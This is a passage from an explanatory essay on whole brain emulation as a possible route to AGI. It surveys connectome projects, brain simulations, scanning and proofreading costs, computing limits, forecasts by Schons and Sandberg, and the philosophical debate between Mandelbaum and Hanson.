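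Many neuroscientists thought a human brain simulation was premature and would take money from better research. In July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped a group of cognitive neuroscientists from its core plans, more than 150 researchers sent an open letter to the Commission, and hundreds more signed later. They objected to the project's narrow aims and to how its leaders ran it, asked for an independent review, and threatened a boycott.

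A mediation committee chaired by Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed a German national research centre, reported in March 2015. It supported the idea of shared computing tools for neuroscience but agreed with much of the criticism, including that the project had raised unrealistic expectations about simulating the whole brain. The project dissolved its three-person executive committee, which included Markram. It then concentrated on databases, brain atlases, simulation software and access to supercomputers, which it combined into a research service called EBRAINS.

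The Human Brain Project spent about €600 million and ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. Outside observers have credited it with a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain and with personalised models that doctors are testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. Those models represent the average activity of whole patches of brain tissue rather than individual neurons. Critics complained that the project remained a collection of separate studies, many of them good, that together did not provide an account of the brain.

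Blue Brain continued separately with money from the Swiss government. It extended its method to a model of rat cortex with about 4.2 million neurons, and closed at the end of 2024 without simulating a whole rodent brain in similar detail. The non-profit Open Brain Institute took over its models and software.

People who had tried to emulate the roundworm blamed a lack of both money and data. The Human Brain Project had plenty of money, though only part of it went to simulation, and the project still could not produce a realistic model of a brain that nobody had measured in enough detail.

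### A cubic millimetre of real wiring

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick said that neuroscientists should not bother to ask for the impossible, such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. MICrONS, a programme funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, came close to providing this.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes work shared by three institutions. At Baylor College of Medicine, researchers held a mouse's head still and let it run on a treadmill while it watched videos. Over several days they recorded the activity of about 75,900 neurons, using the same kind of glowing calcium sensor as the worm and fish experiments. They then sent the mouse to the Allen Institute, where technicians cut the recorded part of its brain into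 almost 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. People took shifts watching the cutting machine day and night for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to ruin several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took six months to image the slices, producing two petabytes of data, and a team at Princeton traced the cells with software.

The map contains more than 200,000 cells, including many that aren't neurons, and 523 million synapses, according to MICrONS Explorer, the project's website. It covers slightly less than a cubic millimetre across the main visual area and three neighbouring ones. People have corrected the software's tracing for only some of the neurons. The recordings also fall short of Crick's request because they cover only excitatory neurons in some layers of the cortex, and calcium signals are too slow to show every spike.

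Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, compared the wiring with what each excitatory neuron responds to. Their main finding was that neurons with similar responses connected to each other more often, both within a layer and across layers and visual areas. Earlier studies had found this pattern in the primary visual cortex, but nobody knew how general it was.

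Ding and colleagues tested whether similar neurons connect more often only because their fibres run close together. They separated what a neuron responds to, such as a certain pattern or movement, from where in the mouse's field of view it responds. After they accounted for how close the fibres came, only similarity in what neurons respond to still predicted which ones connected. The same wiring pattern emerged in artificial networks they trained on a simple classification task. Removing connections between similar units harmed the networks' performance more than removing random connections, which suggests that the pattern is useful.

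This is a problem for Markram's bet. Blue Brain's software generated connections based on the shapes, positions and types of neurons, and deleted many at random. It had no information about what each neuron responds to, so it could not preferentially connect neurons that respond to similar things. Better rules might include this preference, but modellers would then need to know what the neurons respond to before generating the wiring. The preference is also only a tendency, so it doesn't determine whether any particular pair will connect.

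Other studies based on the same map found that inhibitory neurons connect selectively to certain types of cell, and that connections can help distinguish types of neuron that look alike. These findings are useful for building an emulation, but Bae and colleagues published a map and recordings, not a model of the cortex that runs on its wiring.

### Why the digital twin is not an emulation

The MICrONS researchers also trained an artificial neural network to predict how the mouse's neurons will respond to videos (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*). They often call it a "digital twin", although it is not an emulation.

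The network has four parts. One computes what the mouse can see from the position of its eyes, and another takes account of its running and pupil size, which indicate how alert it is. The largest part, the core, turns this information into a set of visual features. It uses standard machine learning components rather than wiring copied from a brain. The last part predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the features at one place in the image.

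The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse. To measure accuracy, they calculated

*score = correlation between predicted and real activity ÷ the best correlation that a perfect model could achieve.*

The division is necessary because neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same video. If this noise limits even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.5, for example, a model that reaches 0.35 scores 0.7.

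In the MICrONS mouse, typical scores for new videos ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, depending on the recording session. Networks trained on one session alone scored between 0.48 and 0.65. In tests on other mice, the twins also predicted responses to moving dots, noise patterns and still images well, though the researchers had trained them only on natural videos.

They are still predictions made without modeling the brain's internal causes. The twin's neurons are only outputs and never influence one another, so deleting one leaves the predictions for all the others unchanged. In a real cortex, silencing a neuron can change the activity of the neurons it connects to, so the twin can't be used for a perturbation test. Lappalainen and colleagues also used machine learning for their fly model, but each of its units represents a neuron and affects the others through connections taken from the connectome.

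The twin contains some indirect information about anatomy. Wang and colleagues predicted a neuron's anatomical type from what the twin had learned about the neuron's responses, and other MICrONS studies used the twin to help predict connections. The twin has no wiring, but these predictions work because wiring and function are related.

The digital twin's main advantage is that researchers can show it any number of new images long after the Allen Institute has sliced up the mouse's brain. The later study *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used it this way to work out what the mapped neurons respond to. Modellers could also use a twin's predictions to fit the missing parameters of a model based on the connectome, although any mistakes in the twin would carry over. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*,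 which tested more than a million images per neuron on digital twins, lists its reliance on predicted responses as its first limitation.

### A whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, a Japanese and American team showed that a computer can run a detailed model of an entire mouse cortex. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented the work at a supercomputing conference, according to the website of Neulite, the software they used. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 connected brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo, which led the project with the Allen Institute.

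The team ran the model on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that was then the seventh fastest in the world. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, so the model is much more detailed than the fly models. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds (GeekWire, 2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, said that detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. At that speed, an hour of a mouse's experience would still take up to 32 hours on the whole machine.

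The team built the model from two Allen Institute databases, one describing types of neuron and the other connections between brain regions. Neither contains a synapse-by-synapse map of a mouse's cortex, so the team had to generate the individual connections from modelling rules, as Blue Brain did. By then, MICrONS had mapped 523 million synapses in a real mouse, about 2% of the number in the simulation.

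The team demonstrated the simulation's speed and size. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a cortex in a resting state, and the simulated mouse does not see, move or learn. The model has no plasticity or neuromodulators and only rough sensory input. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a simulated brain can run well and still be unfinished or wrong. He said that he was talking about technical feasibility and that making the simulation realistic would require many more experiments.

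The cortex also contains only about 10 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons. In May 2026 the Allen Institute still described mouse models as covering certain regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. It added that even with far more computing power, scientists might have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and molecules.

### What computing power can do without the measurements

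The Fugaku run does help the backstop argument in one respect. Sandberg listed enough computing power among the conditions for a human emulation, and the run showed that millions of neurons can be simulated at level 5, which sceptics could once doubt. Arkhipov estimates that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on the same machine. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Arkhipov, say that the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed of the links between processors, not processor speed.

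With a fast computer, modellers can also find out which missing measurements matter most. They can run the model many times with different guesses for the unknown values and see which results stay the same, as Pugliese and colleagues did with the fly's walking circuit. In Markram and colleagues' work, the switch between bursts and irregular firing appeared in all 42 versions of their block, so it probably doesn't depend on the exact connections between individual neurons. If a result changes when modellers change their guess for a value, experimenters know to measure that value next.

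But researchers still need recordings from animals to learn which guess is correct, however fast the model runs, as with the crab's stomach circuit. A model with 26 billion synapses also has vastly more combinations of parameters than that circuit, and running even one of them takes a supercomputer.

Larger simulations can make this problem easy to overlook. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain and 100 trillion synapses. Its model is based on MRI scans, which cannot show individual synapses. To save memory, the software can recalculate synapses from a formula instead of storing them, but only because a formula produced them in the first place. An emulation of a real brain would have to take its synapses from a scan and store them.

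## What scanning and running a human brain would take

Nobody has scanned a whole human brain in enough detail to show its synapses. The largest piece mapped in that detail is about a cubic millimetre, or roughly 0.00007% of a whole brain. A project to map and run a whole brain would need a well-preserved brain, far cheaper scanning and a very large computer. The computer is the closest of the three to existing.

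### What each kind of scan can see

An emulation depends on extremely small parts of the brain. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. Researchers need images with voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 10 to 20 nanometres wide to follow these reliably, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At 20 nanometres, a one-millimetre stretch of axon runs through 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can cause the tracing to continue along the wrong neuron.

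An MRI scanner can image a living person's whole brain, but its voxels are about 100,000 times too wide for emulation. Functional MRI tracks brain activity through slow changes in blood oxygen, and each voxel averages the activity of all the neurons inside it. The mapped sample of human cortex has about 16,000 neurons in 1.05 cubic millimetres. At that density, a voxel one millimetre wide would contain about 15,000 neurons, and a voxel three millimetres wide would contain about 400,000. In the cerebellum, a densely packed region at the back of the brain, a one-millimetre voxel would contain more than half a million.

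Light microscopes can show individual neurons and, with fluorescent labels, where a particular protein is. But they can't resolve details smaller than about 250 nanometres, so neighbouring axons blur together. Electron microscopes can resolve details smaller than ten nanometres, which is enough to see every synapse. They still don't show most receptors, ion channels and other molecules, and they usually miss the electrical connections between cells, which are only about two nanometres wide.

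Scanning a human brain would be much easier at a coarser resolution. A consortium called SYNAPSE plans to X-ray a whole human brain with voxels 300 nanometres wide, and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, scanning a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take a little over two years. The images would show where cells are and where their long fibres go, but not individual synapses.

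Researchers can't make up for a poor scan by recording all of a person's neurons. In one study of eight neurosurgery patients, electrodes picked up at most about 100 neurons at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain individually.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Some researchers hope to learn a lot from coarse scans anyway. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Its researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person. Private donors are funding the work, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

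The project combines a powerful type of functional MRI, with a resolution of about a millimetre, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. MEG can follow activity from one millisecond to the next, but locates it less precisely than MRI does. In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, each person will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced, first in one machine and then in the other. The researchers will use the recordings to train an AI model that predicts brain activity and behaviour.

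The most ambitious part is the "super-resolution modeling hypothesis" in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). The researchers propose that a model forced to match MRI data, MEG data and people's behaviour will show brain activity in finer detail than any of these sources. They hope the detail will rival that of recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

The model might well fill in some detail correctly, because patterns across many experiments rule out many possibilities. But it is unlikely to recover the activity of individual neurons. Many firing patterns among 15,000 neurons have the same average, and even three-neuron models of the crab's stomach circuit could produce the same rhythm with very different synapses. The team plans to test the model on experiments left out of its training and compare it with simpler models. Even if it passes, it would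 be a simulation, like the mouse digital twin, though it could be useful in medicine.

### How much data a whole brain would produce

The cubic millimetre of human cortex came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the map in 2024. Their electron microscope images take up 1.4 petabytes, or 1,400 terabytes. For a whole brain at the same resolution, the total would be

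*1.4 ÷ 1.05 × 1,200,000 = 1,600,000 petabytes*,

or 1.6 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues get 2 to 2.8 zettabytes by assuming voxels 10 nanometres wide and two bytes per voxel. For comparison, they cite an estimate that all the digital storage in the world in 2025 came to about 16 zettabytes.

Existing software can compress electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace. That would reduce the scan's 1.6 zettabytes to about 13 exabytes, a few times what some large commercial data centres hold. If the scan took a year, the microscopes would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression and about five afterwards. Google has built networks within its data centres that carry 13,000 terabits a second. Storing and moving the data would be expensive, but engineers already know how to do it.

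### The cost of scaling up from a mouse

Interpreting the images is harder, because people have to correct the tracing software whenever it breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together. Reviewers of the human sample spent over three and a half hours on each neuron, and the original release included only 104 corrected cells. At that speed, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 150 million people.

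In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Schons, in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives the Trust's figures as $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. The proofreading figure is very uncertain, and Zanichelli and colleagues put it at "upwards of $1 billion".

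Scaling these figures to a human gives only rough estimates. The cost of imaging depends mostly on volume, and a human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's, so imaging one would cost $480 billion to $720 billion. Proofreading depends more on the number of neurons, which is about 1,200 times higher, so it would cost around $9 trillion to $26 trillion. Nobody would have paid that much for a human connectome with the methods of 2023. People running a project that size would surely find cheaper methods, and most human neurons are in the cerebellum, where many cells are small. However, large human neurons could take longer to check than a mouse's.

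Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At $500,000 to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion. The LessWrong estimate of 16,000 microscopes running for one year is based on much faster and cheaper machines.

### Cheaper ways to trace neurons

Three newer methods could bring these costs down. The first, expansion microscopy, enlarges the tissue itself. Technicians soak a thin slice of preserved brain in chemicals that form a gel, then add water so that the gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. If the slice expands 16-fold in each direction, a synapse 300 nanometres wide becomes almost 5,000 nanometres wide, which is large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope.

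In 2025, a team using a version of expansion microscopy called LICONN traced neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron microscope projects. The method can also label chosen molecules in the same images, including proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses. This provides some of the chemical information that electron microscopes miss.

LICONN is still slow. The team needed six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so one such microscope would take about 370 years to scan a mouse brain and 900,000 years to scan a human one. One much faster light microscope, which costs about $175,000 to $250,000, has imaged whole expanded mouse brains in a day each, but its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron. Nobody has yet combined that speed with LICONN's detail.

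Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. The non-profit E11 Bio uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations. Software can match two pieces of a neuron by their barcode even if the tissue between them is damaged. In 2025, E11 Bio reported that the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate in a small piece of mouse brain.

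This will be much harder to do in people. Neurons have to make the proteins while alive, so doctors would need to infect nearly every neuron in someone's brain with engineered viruses before death. One of the better viruses that can be delivered through the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

AI proofreading doesn't have this problem, because it works on images of ordinary tissue. Google's PATHFINDER, also from 2025, was trained on thousands of neurons that people had corrected. It proposes ways to join fragments and rejects those whose result doesn't look like a real neuron. Its developers report that it speeds up proofreading 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic microns an hour (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre).

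If that means an hour of human work, and proofreaders earn $10 an hour, checking a mouse brain would cost

*500 billion cubic microns ÷ 67,200 × $10 = about $74 million.*

Without the 84-fold improvement, the same calculation gives about $6 billion, close to the low end of Wellcome's range. For a human brain, PATHFINDER would reduce the cost from trillions of dollars to about $180 billion, if it works as well throughout the brain as it did on the high-quality images its developers used.

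Schons thinks these methods together could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. Assuming AI takes over nearly all the proofreading, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. The later ones would be cheaper because the microscopes would already exist.

### Preserving a brain

None of this will work on a brain that has decayed. When researchers map a laboratory animal's brain, they pump preservative through it as the animal dies, so the tissue has little time to break down. The human cortex sample was also fresh, because it came from a living patient. After an ordinary human death, brain cells may go without oxygen for hours before anyone can preserve them.

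How much of the brain must be preserved depends on how detailed the emulation is. At a minimum, the axons must stay traceable from end to end and the synapses must keep their size, which modellers can use to estimate synaptic strength. A more detailed model would also need the receptors, ion channels and other molecules to stay in place. The electrical activity at the moment of death probably doesn't matter, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brain activity stops, and those patients can still wake up with their memories.

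The usual preservatives are aldehydes, chemicals that lock proteins in place. Liu and Writer report in a video script from about 2023 that the company Nectome had preserved animal brains by filling them with aldehydes, then cooling them to very low temperatures. They say that such techniques preserve proteins, RNA and the connections between neurons, but that researchers had not yet tested them on human brains.

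Expansion microscopy provides some further evidence that molecules survive preservation. One team used it to locate more than 20 proteins in a single piece of preserved mouse brain. But an emulation might need hundreds of kinds of molecule, and a brain can look intact under a microscope without containing everything a model needs. Running Kaufman's test of learned responses on preserved animal brains would be a better check.

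The backstop argument requires only a generic human brain, so a project could choose the best-preserved one from many donors and estimate missing details from other people's tissue.

### Computing power by level of detail

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second. The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail a brain model needs. The table below shows what different neuron models would require. The first three rows are single-neuron figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, multiplied by 86 billion. The fourth comes from Liu and Writer, who cite a 2021 study that trained an artificial neural network to reproduce one neuron's firing with over 99% accuracy.

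| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ion channels, one compartment | A few hundred to over 1,000 | About 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Ion channels, five compartments | About 1,500 to 5,000 | About 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Artificial network imitating one neuron | 10 million | About 10²¹ |

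Simulating every molecule would take vastly more computing power. Simulations that track individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second, or at most a few millionths, but an ion channel can take thousandths of a second to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

The first three rows leave out the synapses, which usually need more computation than the neurons. A human brain has at least 100 trillion of them. If the program updates each one every tenth of a millisecond, it makes

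*10¹⁴ synapses × 10⁴ updates a second = 10¹⁸ updates a second*,

and each update takes several operations. This fits Schons's estimate of about 10¹⁹ operations a second for a human brain made of very simple neurons.

Computers this fast exist. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. By 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster could in theory reach 10²⁰, using the less precise arithmetic common in AI. So if modeling each neuron as a few compartments is enough, computing speed is no longer a serious obstacle. However, the estimates of the speed required leave out long-term plasticity.

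### Memory and the links between chips

The harder problem is getting data to the processors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak speed of processors has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed at which they can read memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, these rates compound to increases of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Engineers call the growing gap the "memory wall".

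Memory speed limits brain models because they do very little arithmetic with each piece of data. To update a synapse, a processor has to fetch its current state from memory, do a few sums and store the result. Schons estimates that a human brain of simple neurons needs one to three petabytes of memory, spread over about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Reading just one petabyte 10,000 times a second would require every GPU to move 500 terabytes a second, far more than any current GPU can manage.

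Even for a mouse brain, memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single modern GPU can do the arithmetic for simple mouse neurons fast enough. But the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the GPU has 0.288, so storing it would take four to seven GPUs. Spikes then have to travel between GPUs. In a human-sized model, one neuron's output may have to reach thousands of others scattered across the whole machine, and the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for spikes to arrive.

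Programmers can avoid much of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Neurons in the human cortex often fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second, so most synapses would need a few updates a second instead of 10,000. Chips designed for this approach already exist. Intel's Hala Point system supports up to 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is more neurons than a mouse has, but only about a thousandth of the synapses in a human brain. The savings are smaller in very active networks, and most GPU software does not yet update synapses this way.

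### Simulations with tens of billions of neurons

Several teams have run models at close to human scale. In 2021, Japanese researchers simulated a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. They generated the connections from average measurements of the region's anatomy. The model's neurons fired at rates similar to those seen in animals during a reflex that steadies the eyes, but the simulation ran 578 times slower than a real brain.

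A team at Fudan University in China later simulated 86 billion neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 GPUs. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so an hour of brain activity would have taken about three to five days to simulate. According to Schons, the slowdown came mainly from communication between the GPUs, and the model had a tenth to a fifth as many synapses per neuron as a real brain.

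The Fudan team estimated the wiring from MRI scans with voxels three millimetres wide, which showed roughly how strongly regions were connected but not which neurons were connected. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled functional MRI recordings of a person judging pictures, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. That match is weak evidence, because the team had tuned the model to fit the recordings and each voxel averages many neurons.

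These projects show that a computer can simulate as many simple neurons as a human brain has. Neither model could hold a conversation or solve a problem, and nobody had reason to expect it to, because almost all of the wiring was guesswork.

### Budgets and dates

Schons and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 report, have made the most detailed recent forecasts. They expect the first good emulations to be of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and young zebrafish. Schons thinks one could be built in three to eight years for roughly $100 million. The money would pay for recordings and brain maps from many animals, along with work on plasticity and neuromodulation. Researchers could test models with and without each kind of data to learn which details matter before paying to collect them in a larger brain.

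If that succeeds, Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic. Either emulation could cost ten times as much. The mouse emulation could also arrive ten years later, and the human one 20 to 50 years later, possibly as late as the 2090s.

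Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, but that the first human emulation, which would presumably need a connectome, would cost only tens of billions. This is probably because he bases the connectome figure on today's prices for microscopes and storage, while the emulation is more than 20 years away. So the lower figure depends on scanning getting much cheaper in the meantime.

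Other published forecasts agree, but they are not independent of the 2025 report. An Allen Institute article about the report, which quotes Schons and his co-author Arkhipov, also gives three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish and a few decades for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues, in their summary of the report, estimate that a human project would cost $10 billion or more and say it would need a coalition like the one behind the Human Genome Project.

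Schons doubts that AI will shorten these timescales as much as its recent progress might suggest. AI can trace neurons faster, but chemicals still take time to soak into tissue, and people need years of practice to prepare the tissue well. Emulation would also require working out how neurons behave from their structure and molecules alone, which he considers speculative. He thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what kind of data this would take, and is surprised that so few people are working on it.

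## Whether possible emulation makes AGI inevitable

Forecasters usually assume that human emulation will work, but the backstop argument can't rest on that assumption. It also has to account for how long and expensive the project would be, and for the chance that another kind of AI arrives first.

### Whether wiring is enough for a mind

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks whether running a person's connectome would reproduce their intelligence, personality and conscious experience. He grants that the mind is physical, so his doubts don't depend on the existence of souls. He also sets aside the objection that minds need bodies, because adding senses, muscles and surroundings would be much easier than copying the brain.

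One of Mandelbaum's worries is that a connectome leaves out brain chemistry. A drug can make someone sleepy, excited or prone to hallucinations, probably without changing any connections between neurons. If the details that matter lie below the level of neurons, modellers will have to measure and simulate far more. He thinks that if they had to copy every molecule, the project would be unfeasible for a very long time.

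Mandelbaum's other worry is consciousness. Two leading theories hold that a mental state is conscious because of its role in the mind. On one, another thought is about it, and on the other, many mental processes can use it. An emulation could copy such roles. But the philosopher Ned Block defends a third, "biological" theory, on which consciousness depends on the brain's particular machinery. He cites an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can report three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then picks, but only three or four in total if asked for the whole grid. Block infers that people consciously see more than they can report, which is a problem for theories that equate consciousness with being available for report. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled Block's theory out, not that it is right.

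He then argues that an emulation without consciousness might be useless. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a machine that felt nothing might have no desires. Many philosophers think a being without desires can't have beliefs either. A billion such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate.

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a future economy of emulations, replied in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He accepts that nobody can tell whether an emulation would be conscious, and that finer detail makes the project harder. But he says that people who discuss emulation have long known both, and that most of them never expected the pattern of connections to be enough. He rejects the argument about motivation because an emulation, by definition, responds to its inputs as the original brain would, so employers could train,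 pay and supervise it like the original person. He adds that employers don't check whether their present employees' motives are real.

A former student of Mandelbaum's commented that Hanson had attacked a straw man. The commenter read Mandelbaum as arguing that a model built only from a connectome would behave differently from the original, perhaps like a sluggish version of an energetic person. The commenter thought this argument probably fails too, but for other reasons.

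Hanson and Mandelbaum are largely discussing different machines. Hanson is right about any working emulation, but his definition doesn't establish that anyone will build one. Mandelbaum is right to doubt that a connectome alone is enough, and the worm and crab experiments support him, but modellers can include chemistry as well as wiring.

For AGI, brain chemistry matters much more than consciousness. Whether an emulation has experiences affects how people ought to treat it, and whether it is the same person as the original matters to anyone hoping to live forever. Neither affects whether it can do an engineer's job, unless the missing experience also changes its behaviour. Missing neuromodulators clearly could. The fly feeding model does not simulate thirst, and a human model with the same gap might answer questions but never start anything on its own. Hanson's reply does not resolve this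 version of Mandelbaum's worry about motivation, because it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

### Simulating every atom

Someone who believes that whole brain emulation guarantees eventual AGI can answer that, because the brain is physical, some level of detail must be enough to emulate it. If simulating neurons isn't enough, modellers can simulate molecules, and if molecules aren't enough, atoms.

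A rough calculation shows what the last step would cost. A brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time, because atoms vibrate so quickly. Even with only ten operations per atom at each step, running a brain in real time would take

*10²⁶ atoms × 10¹⁵ steps a second × 10 = 10⁴² operations a second.*

That is about 6 × 10²³ times the speed of the supercomputer El Capitan. The figure is an underestimate because it treats atoms as little balls that follow simplified rules. An ordinary computer would need vastly more operations to simulate the quantum mechanics of their electrons.

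Physics doesn't strictly rule out such a machine. Sandberg cites a theoretical limit of 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram for a computer that uses single atoms as bits, so 100 kilograms might be enough. Energy would be a more immediate problem. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If every operation erased a bit, the simulation would use 3 × 10²¹ watts, or about 17,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

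Running the brain a million times more slowly would cut this to roughly 150 times humanity's present energy use, but a minute of thought would take almost two years. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in theory get below the limit, but nobody has built a large one. In Sandberg's own forecasts, emulation was already unlikely to be feasible if it needed more than about 10³³ operations a second, roughly enough to simulate the brain's proteins.

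The simulation also needs starting conditions. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because nobody can obtain adequate models of complex systems such as people. They concede that a system's behaviour may be computable once someone has the right equations and starting conditions. But they argue that nobody could obtain these for a brain, because doing so would require measuring the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and accounting for the energy they exchange with their surroundings.

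The backstop doesn't need such an exact measurement. Water molecules in a living brain constantly change places without destroying the person's abilities, so a modeller could place water at random around the parts that matter, as researchers already do when they simulate single proteins. But the modeller would still have to know which proteins were at each synapse, how many there were, and what chemical state they were in. An atomic simulation could predict how those proteins behave, but it couldn't recover proteins the scan had missed. Simulating atoms therefore reduces the theory that emulation needs, but greatly increases the measurement.

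Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events, and so would not predict what a person will do in an open world. This matters much less for AGI than for forecasting people's behaviour, because a machine can solve problems without predicting what a particular human would have done.

### Which errors a human-like brain can tolerate

Emulation as a backstop for AGI requires only one working human-like brain, so many errors in the emulation wouldn't matter. Healthy brains vary, and people can often think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since modellers will probably have to combine data from many individuals.

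Random errors are the easiest kind to tolerate, because they partly cancel out. Suppose that a neuron has 10,000 equally strong excitatory inputs and that a scan gets each strength wrong by about 30%, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, the error in the total is only about

*30% ÷ √10,000 = 0.3%.*

If the scan overestimates the strength of every synapse by 30%, the total is also 30% too high. Real neurons are more sensitive to such errors than this example suggests, because they receive both excitation and inhibition, and a small error in each can produce a large error in the difference between them.

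Mistakes that affect all synapses of one type are therefore much more dangerous. In the zebrafish circuit that holds the eyes still, strengthening every synapse by 12% could make activity grow out of control. Reversing the effect of glutamate stopped the fly model from rejecting bitter food. Drugs give some idea of the result in people, since a sedative alters one part of the brain's chemistry almost everywhere at once. A low dose leaves someone drowsy but intelligent, and a high dose leaves them unconscious. An emulation stuck in a coma or a seizure would still be human-like, but it wouldn't be AGI.

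Errors in learning rules can also build up. If a faulty rule strengthened synapses by an extra 1% each day, they would be 2.7 times as strong as they should be after 100 days. Living neurons have mechanisms that limit such drift, which an emulation would need to include. An emulation could hold a sensible conversation on its first day and become incoherent within months.

Data from different people also can't fill every gap. Modellers might use many donors to learn how a type of synapse behaves, but averaging two people's wiring could produce a circuit that wouldn't work in either of them. If the first emulation has seizures, its developers will have to find out which parameters are wrong, which will be much harder if they copied the brain without understanding it.

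### Sandberg's forecast and newer ones

In 2014, Sandberg tried to estimate when emulation would arrive by having a computer generate 100,000 possible futures, a method called Monte Carlo modeling. It shows how uncertain guesses about the inputs combine, but it doesn't make those guesses more certain.

Each future started with a random guess at how much detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons. That level of detail determined the computing power required. The program then picked a budget for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for how computing power would grow before levelling off. Together these gave the date when the project could afford its hardware.

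Large-scale research on scanning and interpreting brains began at a random time within 30 years. Scanning then took about ten years on average, while the time needed for the neuroscience varied much more. Emulation arrived when the last piece was ready:

*arrival = the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.*

For example, if the hardware was ready in 2045, scanning in 2040 and the neuroscience in 2068, emulation arrived in 2068.

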